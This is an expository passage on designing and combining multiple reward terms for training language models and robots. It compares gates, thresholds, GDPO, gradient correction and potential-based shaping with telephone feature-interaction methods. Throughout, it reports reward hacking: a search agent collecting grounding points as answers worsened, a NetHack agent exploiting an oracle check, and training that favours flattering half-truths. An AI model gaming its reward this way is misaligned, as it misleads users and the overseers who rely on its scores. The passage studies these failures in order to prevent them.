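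Adishchev and colleagues tested the controller on 1,024 simulated scenarios. It detached the plasma from the wall in 86% of them, kept it detached for at least half a second in 67%, and still had it detached at the end in 58%. Most failures involved high target currents. For the highest third of target currents, the controller lasted to the end in 28% of scenarios. The researchers think some of those targets are physically impossible without extra heating. They report no comparison with a weighted sum, so the results show that a smooth minimum can work on a hard task, but not that it works better.

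The experiment also added a bonus to a minimum. Once the plasma had detached, the controller received an extra point at every step, on top of a reward that never exceeded 1. The bonus made the other targets less important around the moment of detachment, and the controller stretched the plasma much faster than planned. The researchers had expected some loosening and suggest that the stretched shape may make the transition smoother. Targets that also had hard limits kept their importance. For example, the attempt ended if the current strayed more than 50 kiloamperes from its target. A hard limit can therefore protect a requirement that a large bonus would otherwise override.

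### The gate

A gate lets a secondary term count only to the extent that the main term is satisfied. Verma introduced one after the search agent learned to collect points for grounding while its answers got worse. The reward is:

R = f1 + f1 · sigmoid(f1) · (other terms)

Here f1 is the correctness score, from 0 to 1, and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The factor in front of the other terms is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.311 for a score of 0.5 and 0.731 for a perfect score. With approval as the only other term, the medicine example gives:

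A: 1.0 + 0.7311 × 0.2 = 1.146

B: 0.2 + 0.1100 × 1.0 = 0.310

C: 0.7 + 0.4677 × 0.7 = 1.027

A wins, but a more convincing version of C that scored 0.85 on both terms would receive 1.356 and beat it. The gate reduces what a partly correct answer can earn from approval but doesn't eliminate it. If the designer instead counted approval only for replies with correctness of at least 0.9, A would get 1.2 and the improved C only 0.85.

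The gate works better against the problem Verma designed it for. In the earlier example, the plain sum discouraged a second search with a penalty of 0.15. Suppose answers are either right or wrong, and the second search raises the chance of a right one from 30% to 40%. With the gate, the penalty applies only to right answers, which earn 1 − 0.731 × 0.15 = 0.89. The average reward rises from 0.30 to about 0.36, so the agent has a reason to search again. The same 10-point gain is enough as long as the chance of being right after one search is below about 81%.

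A gate's counterpart in software is a feature's precondition, such as the rule that pedestrian protection brakes only if the car has detected a pedestrian. Verma's gate opens gradually, whereas a precondition either holds or does not. The practical benefit of a gradual gate is that a nearly correct answer gets some credit for good behaviour, which gives training a direction in which to improve the model. This kind of training never differentiates the reward, so it does not need the differentiability that Verma gives as the reason for a smooth gate.

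#### Evidence from ablations

Verma compared the full design with four simpler ones. Correctness alone and the plain sum both did worse. The version without the method for keeping outputs varied did not fail outright, but its accuracy was erratic and it got worse at questions that need several documents. A gate with a fixed value gave the worst results, so Verma concludes that the timing of the extra terms matters more than their strength.

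That conclusion is doubtful. Multiplying the extra terms by a constant produces another weighted sum, so if the terms were otherwise the same, the fixed gate differed from the plain sum only in its weights. Its poor result may come from bad weights, or from chance, since the comparisons rest on few runs.

The final agent was not especially accurate either. Verma reports an average of 28.2% on six sets of questions, against 33.9% for Search-R1, a published agent with a somewhat smaller model, though Verma's agent did better on two of the six. Some of the gap came from other causes, including a document collection that covered obscure facts poorly. The gate seems to have removed one way of cheating, but it didn't provide the other skills a good search agent needs.

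#### When the gate stays shut

A gate does nothing useful if the main term is almost always zero. Suppose the model gives eight answers to each question, and each answer has a 1% chance of being correct. About 92% of these groups of eight will contain no correct answer, so every reward in them will be zero and the model will learn nothing from them. Verma recommends training on worked examples first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier tasks.

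Another remedy is to leave some terms outside the gate. For agents that fill in forms on websites, Verma proposes three classes:

- Terms that always count, such as valid commands, safety rules and a penalty for repeating the same action.
- Rewards for progress, which count only when a program confirms that the state of the website has changed, for instance that a field contains the correct value.
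- Terms for efficiency and style, which count only after success or confirmed progress.

The first class also repairs a weakness of the original formula, which gates penalties as well as rewards and so does not penalize a completely wrong answer for wasted searches or unreadable commands. If the penalties on a correct answer exceed its other rewards by more than 1.37, its total falls below zero and a wrong answer scores higher. A designer can prevent this by capping the penalties. But terms that always count should be small, because they bring back some of the problem the gate was meant to solve by letting a model earn points for valid commands without finishing the task.

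### When the complete answer is unavailable

The rules that select A in the medicine example do so partly because A is available. If a user asks about a new medicine and the assistant does not know enough to answer completely, it can only refer the user to a pharmacist, as in B, or give the half-truth.

Strict priority for correctness now selects C, by 0.7 to 0.2, and so does the gate, by 1.027 to 0.310. The sum and the minimum still select C. A threshold of 0.9 excludes both replies, so it can't choose between them. Putting approval first selects B, but it would also select pure flattery on other questions. A rule that passed every test while A was available can therefore fail in a new environment.

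The reward still has no term for honesty, and no combination rule can add one. With a separate honesty threshold, any of these rules selects B because it is the only reply left.

### Conflicts that the training arithmetic creates

A reward may rank every answer correctly and still train a model badly, because the training algorithm converts the scores into advantages before using them. In group-relative training, the usual method adds up the terms and then normalizes the total, which loses information. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* calls this loss "reward collapse".

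GDPO, from Liu and colleagues, normalizes the terms separately before adding them. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the method's last step, which rescales the advantages across the whole batch so that they don't grow with the number of terms.

Consider a group of two answers, one of which scores 0 on both terms. The other satisfies either one term or both:

| The better answer satisfies | Its advantage if the total is normalized | Its advantage under GDPO, before the last step |
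|---|---|---|
| One term | +0.71 | +0.71 |
| Both terms | +0.71 | +1.41 |

GDPO preserves a distinction that the usual method loses. Liu and colleagues report that it improved format and correctness when they trained models to call tools, and that correctness kept rising throughout training. But GDPO does not resolve the conflict in the medicine example. If A, B and C form a group, A and B each get −0.17 and C gets +0.33, so training still reinforces the half-truth.

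Normalizing each term separately can also create a new conflict. Suppose a right answer scores 1 for correctness and 0.50 for brevity, and a wrong answer scores 0 and 0.51. The right answer has the higher sum, 1.50 to 0.51. Under GDPO with equal weights, however, it gets +0.71 for correctness and −0.71 for brevity, so a trivial difference in length cancels the whole difference in correctness. Doubling the weight on correctness after normalization restores an advantage of +0.71. The effect is less extreme in larger groups, but any term that hardly varies still gains influence.

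#### A failed attempt with a search agent

Verma partly blames this effect for the failure of a similar method on the search agent. That method, Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization, has the same initials and also normalizes each term separately. None of its four versions did better than the gated reward. Verma argues that grounding, cost and correctness tended to rise together, so their separate advantages partly cancelled, and that correctness no longer dominated.

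The runs were too short and troubled to support Verma's description of this as a clean negative result. One version crashed or became unstable, another ran out of memory at about step 213, and a third had learned nothing by about step 250. Verma has no measured result for the fourth. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) describes another search agent that uses the GDPO of Liu and colleagues, so researchers have made different choices for the same kind of task. Verma's report is a good reason to compare the two methods on a new task, but not to rule out separate normalization.

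#### Terms that pull the model in opposite directions

A different remedy, from robotics, leaves the scores alone and changes how they affect the model. For each term, the training algorithm can calculate a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would raise that term fastest. Two terms conflict at a given moment if their gradients are more than 90 degrees apart, because a small step along one term's gradient then lowers the other term.

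Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, divide a robot's reward into task terms, such as running at the right speed, and terms that keep its movements realistic, such as a penalty for using too much force. When a penalty's gradient g conflicts with a task gradient t, they remove the conflicting part:

g′ = g − [(g · t) / |t|²] t

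For example, let t = (1, 0) and g = (−0.5, 1). The penalty cancels half of the movement towards the task, so the sum is (0.5, 1). After the correction, g′ = (0, 1) and the sum is (1, 1), so the robot makes full progress on the task and still responds to the rest of the penalty. When two task terms or two penalties conflict, the method adjusts both.

Munn and colleagues compared this method with standard training on 13 simulated robot tasks, using ten runs of each. The method earned more reward on ten tasks. Four of those gains and one loss, of about 1.4%, were statistically significant. The average gain was 4.6%, measured as the difference between the two rewards divided by their mean. Tasks with more conflicts between gradients tended to gain more.

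The average rises to 9.5% if it includes two tasks that the researchers made harder by adding terms. Most of that increase comes from a task with a running humanoid, where the gain was 79.7%. The gain on the other, a throwing task, was 2.6%. Ranking the terms by priority helped on these two tasks but made almost no difference on the original 13. Without the ranking, the gain on running fell to 30.5%, and performance on throwing was 65% worse than with standard training. The method slowed training by as much as 54%, and the number of pairs to check grows quickly as designers add terms.

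The researchers measured success by the total reward, so these results do not show that the robots behaved better in ways the reward did not measure. If the terms have equal priority, the method may only help a model reach the half-truth sooner. If correctness has priority over approval, training for approval can no longer move the model away from a more correct answer, at least while the training steps are small. The method then works much like strict priority and has the same weakness when the complete answer is unavailable.

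Munn and colleagues also rescale all the terms by a common factor, because normalizing each one separately would erase the differences in size between them. GDPO is designed to erase those differences. Training should preserve them if a designer set them to express what matters most, but removing them is an improvement if they merely reflect the scales that different teams happened to use.

### Which rule for which conflict

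A reward can use several of these rules at once, for example a threshold for honesty, a gate for style and a weighted sum for the rest. The designer can choose each rule by asking how the conflict it handles should be resolved.

| Rule | Conflict it handles | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Some of one quality is worth giving up for more of another, and the compromises are acceptable | A harmful compromise gets the highest total |
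| Strict priority | One quality matters more than any amount of another | The lower term counts only in ties, then takes over when every answer fails the higher one |
| Threshold | One quality has a clear minimum standard | The threshold is in the wrong place, or no answer reaches it |
| Minimum | The system needs every quality, and a failure on one makes the rest useless | An answer that is mediocre at everything beats one that is excellent at something |
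| Gate | A secondary quality has value only if the main goal succeeds | The main goal almost never succeeds, or partial success opens the gate too far |
| A separate rule for each group of terms | Different behaviours call for different kinds of compromise | The groups affect each other through the model |
| Normalizing each term separately | Terms have different scales by accident, or a summed score hides which terms an answer satisfied | Trivial differences on a minor term cancel important ones |
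| Correcting gradients by priority | Secondary terms slow down learning of the main task | Training takes longer, and any error in the main term remains |

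## Designing terms so that fewer conflicts can arise

A combination rule settles conflicts between existing terms. Telephone engineers also looked for ways to organize features so that fewer conflicts would arise and they could add a new feature without rewriting the old ones.

### Features as boxes in a chain

Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave conceived the best-known design, Distributed Feature Composition (DFC), in December 1996. Each feature is a separate program called a box, and a call between telephones passes through a chain of boxes. Bond, Cheung and colleagues describe the links between boxes as "little telephone calls" in *Experience with Component-Based Development of a Telecommunication Service*. A box receives a call on one side and places one on the other, so it works the same way whether its neighbour is a telephone or another feature. When a box has nothing to do, it passes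 every signal along unchanged.

A separate program, the router, builds the chain. Each time a box places a little call, the router checks who is calling whom, which features they subscribe to and which features take precedence, then picks the next box. A box can influence the route only in a few permitted ways, such as changing the number called. Because the router holds the order of the boxes, an engineer can add a feature by writing one new box and giving it a place in that order.

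The order can determine whether a call gets through, as in this example based on one of Zave's. Bob subscribes to Quiet Time, which asks callers whether their call is urgent and disconnects those who say no. He also has Selective Call Forwarding set to send Alice's calls to his mobile phone. Alice calls about something that isn't urgent.

| Step | Quiet Time first | Forwarding first |
|---|---|---|
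| 1 | Quiet Time asks Alice whether the call is urgent | Forwarding recognizes Alice and changes the number called to Bob's mobile |
| 2 | Alice says no, and Quiet Time disconnects her | The router continues the chain from the mobile number, without Quiet Time |
| 3 | Forwarding never receives the call | Bob's mobile rings |

Bob wanted Alice's calls to reach him, so forwarding should come first. That order also works for other callers, because forwarding passes their calls on to Quiet Time, which screens them as usual. An engineer can correct the mistake by swapping two entries in the router's list, without changing either box.

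Features still interact in DFC. Zave's list of papers, *About Feature Interaction*, describes these interactions as a by-product of modularity. But DFC gives engineers one place to look for many of them and to choose the outcome they want.

AT&T used the design for CallVantage, its first public internet telephone service. Bond and colleagues delivered 11 advanced features for a customer trial within two months of starting, including ten-way calling and a feature that rings several telephones to find the subscriber. A typical call between two subscribers passed through about 20 boxes. The developers found very few bugs in the features, and most maintenance work came from connecting the service to other internet equipment, which was immature. *Distributed Feature Composition*, the project's history, says CallVantage served 100,000 customers. AT&T's internal teleconferencing service, which the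 team also built with DFC, carried millions of user minutes each working day.

These are the developers' own accounts, and no other team built the same features in a different way for comparison. They do show that the design could support a commercial service, although the team struggled throughout the project to make the software fast enough. Bond and colleagues also call DFC "radical and unpopular" in the industry, because it put modularity ahead of performance and existing standards. A later Java standard for internet telephone servers incorporated DFC.

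### Conflicts that no order can fix

Some features conflict whichever runs first. *Maintaining Telephone Switching Software Requirements* (Bredereke, 2002) gives the example of call screening and call forwarding. Parents use screening to block a number, so their child sets the home telephone to forward calls to that number and then dials home. If screening runs first, it checks only the home number and lets the call through.

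Running forwarding first would catch the child. But if a subscriber who has blocked long-distance calls visits a friend in another town and forwards calls there, screening would then block every incoming call.

Bredereke traces the problem to a concept that changed without anyone writing it down. Screening dates from when the number dialled identified the person reached, and forwarding separated the two. The remedy is to build the system in layers, with forwarding in a lower layer and every feature that relies on a "called person" above it. Screening could then check the final destination of calls the subscriber places and ignore calls other people place, which would solve both cases.

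The telephone networks of the time made this difficult. Under the Intelligent Network standard, engineers attached each new service directly to the basic call, and no service could build on another. Each service also defined its own use of the telephone's few buttons. Pressing "#" during a credit card call ended the call and started another, but voice mail owners pressed the same button to identify themselves. A traveller who used a credit card call to check voice mail could not use "#" for both. Bredereke proposed that a single unit in each company control all such signals, and that services refer only to meanings, such as "end this call".

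By this standard, DFC solves only part of the problem. Bredereke criticizes it for keeping every feature independent, which prevents features from building on one another in an organized way, and for leaving each box to handle its own button signals.

Layers don't settle every conflict either. Kolberg and Magill examined Tina, a layered telephone architecture, and found that many familiar interactions could still happen. For example, if a caller who hides their number rings someone who pays to see callers' numbers, the architecture doesn't determine whose wish should prevail.

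Correctness and approval can conflict in the same way, so no structure will reconcile them fully. But many reward terms express no goal of their own and exist only to help the model learn, for example by giving points for getting partway through a task. A designer can write these terms so that they never change which policy is best.

### Rewards that cannot change the best policy

Shaping, which adds reward to guide a learner towards a distant goal, can go badly wrong. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quote Randløv and Alstrøm on an experiment with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles.

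Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which estimates how promising that state is. Moving from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, the learner gains the increase in potential when it moves forward and loses the same amount when it moves back.

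Klassen's version of the bicycle problem has four positions in a row, followed by the goal. The agent loses 1 point for each move between positions and earns 100 for the last move, to the goal. The four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has a potential of 9. The table compares potential-based shaping with a plain bonus of 3 for each forward move between positions.

| Route | Task reward | With a plain bonus | With potentials |
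|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One step back on the way | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Ten steps back on the way | 77 | 116 | 86 |

With the plain bonus, going back and forth raises the score, because each step back and forward again loses 2 points but gains 3. With potentials, the step back loses the 3 points that the next step forward regains, so a route with one such detour scores 2 points less than the direct route.

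The general proof works because intermediate potentials cancel. Over T steps, the total extra reward is:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these potentials cancel. If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever a task can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on the starting point and not on what the learner does. In the example, setting the goal's potential to zero would take 9 points off the last move and restore the original totals of 97, 95 and 77.

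The sum of two such terms has the same form:

[γΦ₁(s′) − Φ₁(s)] + [γΦ₂(s′) − Φ₂(s)] = γ[Φ₁(s′) + Φ₂(s′)] − [Φ₁(s) + Φ₂(s)]

Two potential-based reward terms add up to a single term with potential Φ₁ + Φ₂. Twenty teams could each write such a term without consulting the others, and nobody would need to check the 190 pairs for a change in the best policy. Weighting the terms doesn't change the best policy either, since a multiple of a potential is still a potential. The teams only have to use the same discount factor and set their potentials to zero at the end of the task.

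The guarantee also holds in environments the designer never considered. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that even an incorrect potential leaves the order of policies unchanged. Ng and colleagues proved that no other added reward offers this guarantee, apart from a rescaling of the original reward, unless the designer knows more about the environment. This fits Skalse and colleagues' theorem about hackable rewards, because a potential-based term avoids hacking only by leaving the original ranking of all policies unchanged.

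#### Limits of the guarantee

A term that never changes the best policy cannot add a goal. If the designer in the medicine example wrote approval as a potential, options A, B and C would all receive the same extra reward, because each reply ends the task and the potential must be zero at the end. Correctness alone would then select A, avoiding the half-truth only because approval no longer affects the choice.

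*Length Value Model* (2026), for example, proposes using a prediction of an answer's remaining length as a potential. This gives the model feedback at every token but does not reward short answers as such. A designer who will accept some loss of accuracy for shorter answers needs an ordinary brevity term, and must check it for conflicts with the other reward terms.

A designer can still use separate terms to express the intended behaviour and to help the robot learn it. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated humanoid learning to run, suggests simple rewards for the first and potentials for the second. It also says that most successful work in robotics has used ordinary shaping, which, unlike potentials, is not guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged.

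Potential-based terms preserve mistakes in the main reward too. In the NetHack case, a potential-based message reward would not have removed the 50 points for hallucinating the oracle, and the agent might still have learned enough from the messages to discover the trick.

The theorem also doesn't cover how a model behaves before it reaches the optimum. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several learning algorithms, adding a potential-based reward has the same effect on updates as using the potential as the initial estimate of future reward. A good estimate speeds up learning and a bad one slows it down, so a partly trained policy can depend heavily on the potentials. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes experiments by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to a potential changed how well neural networks learned, although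 in theory it should make no difference.

In group-relative training, the term may have no effect. If the algorithm compares only the total rewards of several answers to one prompt, and γ = 1, every answer gets the same extra reward, −Φ(s₀), and subtracting the group average removes it. The potential can help only if the algorithm gives credit to individual steps.

Sources differ on whether the guarantee still holds when a designer revises the potential during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* says that it does, while *Length Value Model* warns that it no longer applies directly. Bahrpeyma's review helps explain the difference. The guarantee holds if each step uses the potential in force when the learner leaves a state and the one in force when it arrives at the next, but fails if the algorithm reuses stored steps and updates only one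 of the two potentials. If the potential depends on the learner's own estimates, the guarantee does not automatically extend to the original task.

### Combining goals with guarantees

Other methods let a designer combine goals under stronger assumptions. A reward machine is a state machine that tracks how far a task has progressed and applies a different reward at each stage. It suits goals that have to be achieved in order.

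For the account assistant in the section on formal models, each look-up reduced the reward by 0.1, so under the plain sum guessing was the better choice whenever a look-up had less than a 25% chance of success. A reward machine could prevent this by having two stages, "no record" and "record found", and rewarding a correct reply only in the second. Guessing would then earn nothing, while looking until the record is found would earn an average of 1 − 0.1/p, where p is the chance that a look-up succeeds. Looking would therefore be better whenever p is above 10%.

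This makes the assistant behave as intended with more databases, but not all of them. When the chance of success is below 10%, the penalties for the look-ups outweigh the reward for the final reply, so the best policy is to reply immediately without the record. The machine also relies on a program that detects when a stage is complete. If that program can be fooled, as the check for the oracle was, the machine will move to the next stage by mistake.

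A designer can add a potential for each stage to guide learning. Bahrpeyma notes that the ordinary theorem covers this as long as the state includes the current stage.

A task algebra combines goals with operations such as "and" and "or". For each goal, the agent learns what it would earn by finishing in each possible end state. To combine two goals with "and", it takes the lower of the two values for each end state, and for "or" it takes the higher. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for collecting the right object and none for the wrong one, and loses 1 point per step. A blue circle and a red square are each one step away, and a blue square is three steps away.

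| Object collected | Goal: blue | Goal: square | Blue and square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue circle | 9 | −1 | −1 |
| Red square | −1 | 9 | −1 |
| Blue square | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The robot goes to the blue square without any training on the combined goal. The best value for either goal alone is 9, and the robot can't tell from those two numbers that they belong to different objects, so it has to keep a value for each object.

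Taking the lower value is the minimum rule, which selected the half-truth in the medicine example. It works for the robot because each object either satisfies a goal or fails it, so no object can be chosen for being mediocre on both. The usual guarantee for such an algebra also requires that the robot's moves have predictable results and that the goals differ only in which end states they reward.

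Few language tasks meet these conditions, because there are far too many possible answers to learn a value for each and correctness is often a matter of degree. But the idea can still expose a conflict. If the designer requires a score of at least 0.9 for each goal in the medicine example, A satisfies correctness, B satisfies approval and no answer satisfies both. The designer then knows they have to compromise on one goal. Selecting C by the plain sum hid this conflict.

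### Evidence from language models

The most detailed recent test on language models gets its results by giving up the guarantee. In *Tev*, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) train agents on long computer tasks, such as turning six months of messy retail data into a clean database. They build each task from a hidden correct solution, so a program can compare the agent's files with that solution after every turn and calculate a potential between 0 and 1.

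With a reward only for complete success, a weak model would often fail every attempt in a group and learn nothing from it, as with a gate that stays shut. The researchers therefore keep a quarter of the final potential as part of the reward:

R = (1 if the task passes, otherwise 0) + 0.25 × Φ(final state)

Although an attempt that passes always earns more than one that fails, a policy that never passes can earn more on average than one that sometimes does. For example, a policy that passes 10% of the time and otherwise makes no progress earns an average of 0.125, while one that never passes but always reaches a potential of 0.8 earns 0.2. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that such reversals are possible.

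They compared several rewards on a model with 9 billion parameters:

| Training | Average score | Average of the best score in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Reward for success only | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Success, plus the potential at every turn | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Success, plus the change in potential at every turn | 0.29 | 0.40 |

Rewarding the potential itself rather than changes in it caused more attempts to run out of space before the agent submitted its work. As with the plain bonus for the bicycle, the agent could keep collecting reward without finishing. Rewarding changes avoided some of this, but the advantage is modest. The share of tasks the model solved at least once in five attempts rose from 6% to 11%, which appears to be one extra task out of about 18.

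None of the shaped rewards in this comparison set the final potential to zero, so the experiment shows that measuring progress can help a language model but doesn't test the guaranteed form. Hu and colleagues also took a precaution similar to DFC's separate boxes. The program that scores progress shares no code with the one that checks the final result, so a bug in one doesn't automatically affect the other.

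Other recent papers use the theorem without testing it. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves a version for programs that control language-model agents, but its experiments set every potential to zero. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) treats the formula as a guide to what makes a good reward for each proof step, but does not claim the guarantee.

Rewards that language models write or supply also usually lack the guarantee of policy invariance that potential-based terms have. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) acknowledges this about its own generated rewards and warns that repeated bonuses can favour longer attempts. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) makes the same criticism of Motif, the system that trained the NetHack agent, and proposes turning a language model's judgements into a potential instead. The case for using many potential-based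 terms together is mathematical, and none of these papers tests whether a large model trained on them has fewer conflicts.

### Fewer terms, clear owners and a procedure for changes

The simplest precaution for terms that express real goals is to use fewer of them. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) observes that each added shaping component gives the policy something new to exploit. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that designers must calibrate every auxiliary term, and that a term weighted too heavily can displace the main objective. Cutting five terms to four reduces the number of pairs from ten to six, and the number of groups of two or more from 26 to 11.

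But removing terms can also do harm, as Kulkarni and colleagues found when they removed the reward for tool calls that ran without errors. The medicine example needs an extra term for honesty. A better approach is to ask what each term is for. If a term expresses a goal, the designer keeps it and checks it against the others. If it only helps the model learn, the designer can try rewriting it as a potential. The designer should remove a term if nobody can say what it is for.

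Reward designers could also adapt Bredereke's proposal for a single unit in charge of telephone signals by making one person or team responsible for each behaviour that several terms affect, such as the length of answers or the number of searches. Someone responsible for searching as a whole would have had a reason to add up the penalties in Verma's reward. This only works for known behaviours, so nobody would have been responsible for goblins.

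Designers who add a term should also review the older ones. When telephone engineers extend a basic concept, such as a call between two people, Bredereke expects them to inspect at least most of the services that make connections and revise many of them. Reward designers face a similar change when a model that only wrote text begins to use tools. A brevity grader that counts the words in the final answer may have worked well before, but it doesn't count the new tool calls. Explicit interfaces help telephone engineers find the affected services, and reward designers can find the affected graders by checking the assumptions they wrote down for each one.

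The review could have four steps:

1. Decide whether the new term adds a goal or only helps the model learn.
2. Find the older terms that affect the same behaviour or rely on a concept that has changed.
3. Check whether their written assumptions still hold.
4. Add the new term to the full current reward, and measure again what each older term was meant to protect.

The last step would have given a warning in the invented GPT-4o example. Testing each new term separately against the original reward would have given the honest reply the same lead every time, but measuring again after each addition would have shown the lead shrinking, a good reason to stop before adding the third term.

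### Limiting a term to one context

Designers may also try to prevent conflicts by applying a term only where it is needed. This works well in DFC, where the router leaves a feature's box out of the chain if the customer doesn't subscribe to it, so the feature's code has no effect on the call. OpenAI limited its reward for the Nerdy personality in a similar way, but mentions of goblins still spread to other conversations.

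To see why, consider a simple model in which the log-odds that an answer mentions a goblin are b in an ordinary conversation and b + n in a Nerdy one. Training rewards goblins only in Nerdy conversations, where a small increase in b helps exactly as much as an equal increase in n. Standard gradient training therefore raises both by the same amount. By the time the odds of a goblin in Nerdy conversations have quadrupled, half of the increase in log-odds has come from b, so the odds in ordinary conversations have doubled.

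If the model had no separate parameter for Nerdy conversations, the odds would rise fourfold in both. This is closer to the parallel rise that OpenAI observed. A real model has billions of parameters, and a designer can't tell in advance how much of a habit will end up in the shared ones.

Keeping separate parameters for each personality would come closer to the isolation of a DFC box, but the developer would have to train and maintain each set. The developer could instead include ordinary conversations in the same training and penalize goblins there, which would push b down while n continued to rise. But the developer would first have to know that goblins were the problem, and the penalty would be another term that could conflict with the rest. A general penalty for departing from the previous model's answers in ordinary conversations would also discourage habits nobody has noticed, but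 it would hold back improvements that other terms were meant to produce there.

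## Resolving conflicts while the system runs

Even careful design leaves some conflicts unresolved, because nobody may have all the parts in one place before the system runs. *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions in Evolving Telecommunications Systems* (Reiff-Marganiec, 2002) explains how this happened to telephone companies. Experienced designers could once settle interactions in advance, because there were few features and one company wrote most of them. Deregulation then brought in features from competitors, who kept their source code secret, and an operator might first encounter a new feature when it was already running. The older switching software was also fragile and badly documented, so engineers could not safely change it to accommodate new features.

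Run-time methods detect and resolve conflicts during a call. Calder and colleagues note that these methods act on the real system, so they avoid the errors that come from working with a model of it. But they slow down live calls, and they must resolve each conflict immediately, often with little information about the features involved.

### Feature managers and rollback

A feature manager is a program that sits between the telephone hardware and the features and controls which messages reach which feature. The simplest kind uses tables of incompatible pairs, like those described earlier, which someone has to fill in. Calder and colleagues describe how Tsang and Magill avoided filling in tables by running each feature alone in an isolated network, recording its behaviour as a "signature", and using the signatures to detect interference in the live network.

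Marples and Magill (1998), in *The Use of Rollback to Prevent Incorrect Operation of Features*, developed a manager that needs no information about the features beforehand. They borrowed the idea from databases, where a program can try out a change and then either commit it or undo it. In Reiff-Marganiec's account, the method works as follows:

1. Each feature runs inside a "cocoon", a layer of software that can copy the feature and restore an earlier state.
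2. When an event occurs, such as a second incoming call, the manager sends it to every feature and collects the responses.
3. If no feature responds, the call continues as usual. If several respond, the manager treats this as an interaction.
4. The manager passes the first response, even if it is the only one, to copies of the features. If it sets off another feature, that is an interaction too. The manager collects the reactions and continues until nothing more happens. The result is one possible future of the call.
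5. If there were other responses, it rolls the copies back and tries the next one, until it has a tree of possible futures.
6. A human operator picks a branch, and the manager carries it out. If the same interaction happens again, the manager reuses the earlier choice.

For call waiting and call forwarding when busy, the tree starts with two branches, one where the exchange plays the call-waiting tone and one where it forwards the second caller. The manager detects the conflict without any information about what either feature is for. But it misses cases where one feature stops an event from reaching another, because the second feature then never responds. It also needs access to every message, which is possible in an office switchboard but not in a public network.

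Waiting for an operator is impractical during a call, so Reiff-Marganiec replaced the operator with general rules. These discard undesirable branches, then give precedence to the remaining branches that satisfy the most features or the highest-priority features.

### Negotiating for another option

Rollback is limited to what the features already propose. In *A Negotiation Protocol for a Telecommunications Service Provisioning Environment*, Griffeth and Velthuijsen look for other alternatives. Suppose a caller has an unlisted number and the person called pays to see callers' numbers. If the caller is willing to be identified and the other person only wants to know who is calling, the network can display the caller's name instead.

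Each user has a software agent that stores which operations the user accepts. The agents share a hierarchy of goals, in which "identify the caller" might stand above "show the number" and "show the name". When an agent rejects a proposal, it looks up the goal behind the proposal and searches for an acceptable way to achieve it. A separate negotiator passes proposals between the agents and prevents the exchange from continuing forever.

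The right outcome can depend on a purpose that is not stated in the request. In another of their examples (with names added here), Kim's telephone asks callers for a code, and Frank forwards his calls to it. If Frank is visiting Kim, and Kim uses the code only to avoid unwanted conversations, Frank's friends should get through without it. If the code protects the telephone line, they should have to enter the code. An agent that guesses the purpose wrongly will negotiate the wrong result.

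In the medicine example, the same approach suggests a fourth reply that tactfully states all the facts, including the danger. A designer who treats approval as a sign that users want considerate help, rather than as a goal in itself, has a reason to look for that reply before choosing among the other three.

Companies made little use of these methods. Calder and colleagues found only two apparent industrial implementations of run-time techniques, the Touring Machine platform and Mitel's MediaPath. Both used negotiation, and in MediaPath the features exchanged information through a shared "blackboard". Calder and colleagues speculated that companies had handled most problems at design time, and that the necessary changes to the network cost too much.

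### Ending the call

Many run-time methods resolved a conflict by ending the call. Calder and colleagues argue that this is less crude than it sounds, because a single call is cheap and ending it annoys a few people at most. A sophisticated resolution takes more computing time and may still confuse them.

Ending a call also leaves the network in a known state, from which the caller can dial again. An AI agent needs a default with the same properties. For an assistant that only answers questions, the closest equivalent is to decline and refer the user to someone who can help, as option B does in the medicine example.

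Stopping is riskier for an agent that acts. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database and has deleted half the old ones when two of its instructions conflict. If it stops there, the company may have no complete set of records. A better default is to return to the last point when the data were complete and ask a person what to do. The agent can do this if it has been working on a copy, as Marples and Magill's manager does. It cannot take back a payment or an email, so it should check for conflicts before taking such steps.

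The default also affects later training. If asking a person earns no reward and a half-truth earns 1.4, training will favour policies that avoid asking. Designers therefore have to either decide how to score interrupted tasks or leave them out of the training data.

### Weakening a requirement

Ending the call abandons both features' requirements, and a fixed priority abandons one. Chu and colleagues instead relax one or both requirements by the smallest amount that lets the features work together.

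They write requirements in Signal Temporal Logic, which describes how measured quantities should behave over time. For example:

□₍₀,₂₎ (altitude > 5)

The box means "always", so the drone must stay above 5 metres from second 0 to second 2. A formula in this logic is either true or false, and it also has a robustness, which is the margin by which it is met or missed. For an "always" requirement, the robustness is the lowest margin in the period. If the drone's altitude is 6, 3 and 5.5 metres at seconds 0, 1 and 2, the margins are 1, −2 and 0.5. The robustness is therefore −2, and the drone has broken the requirement.

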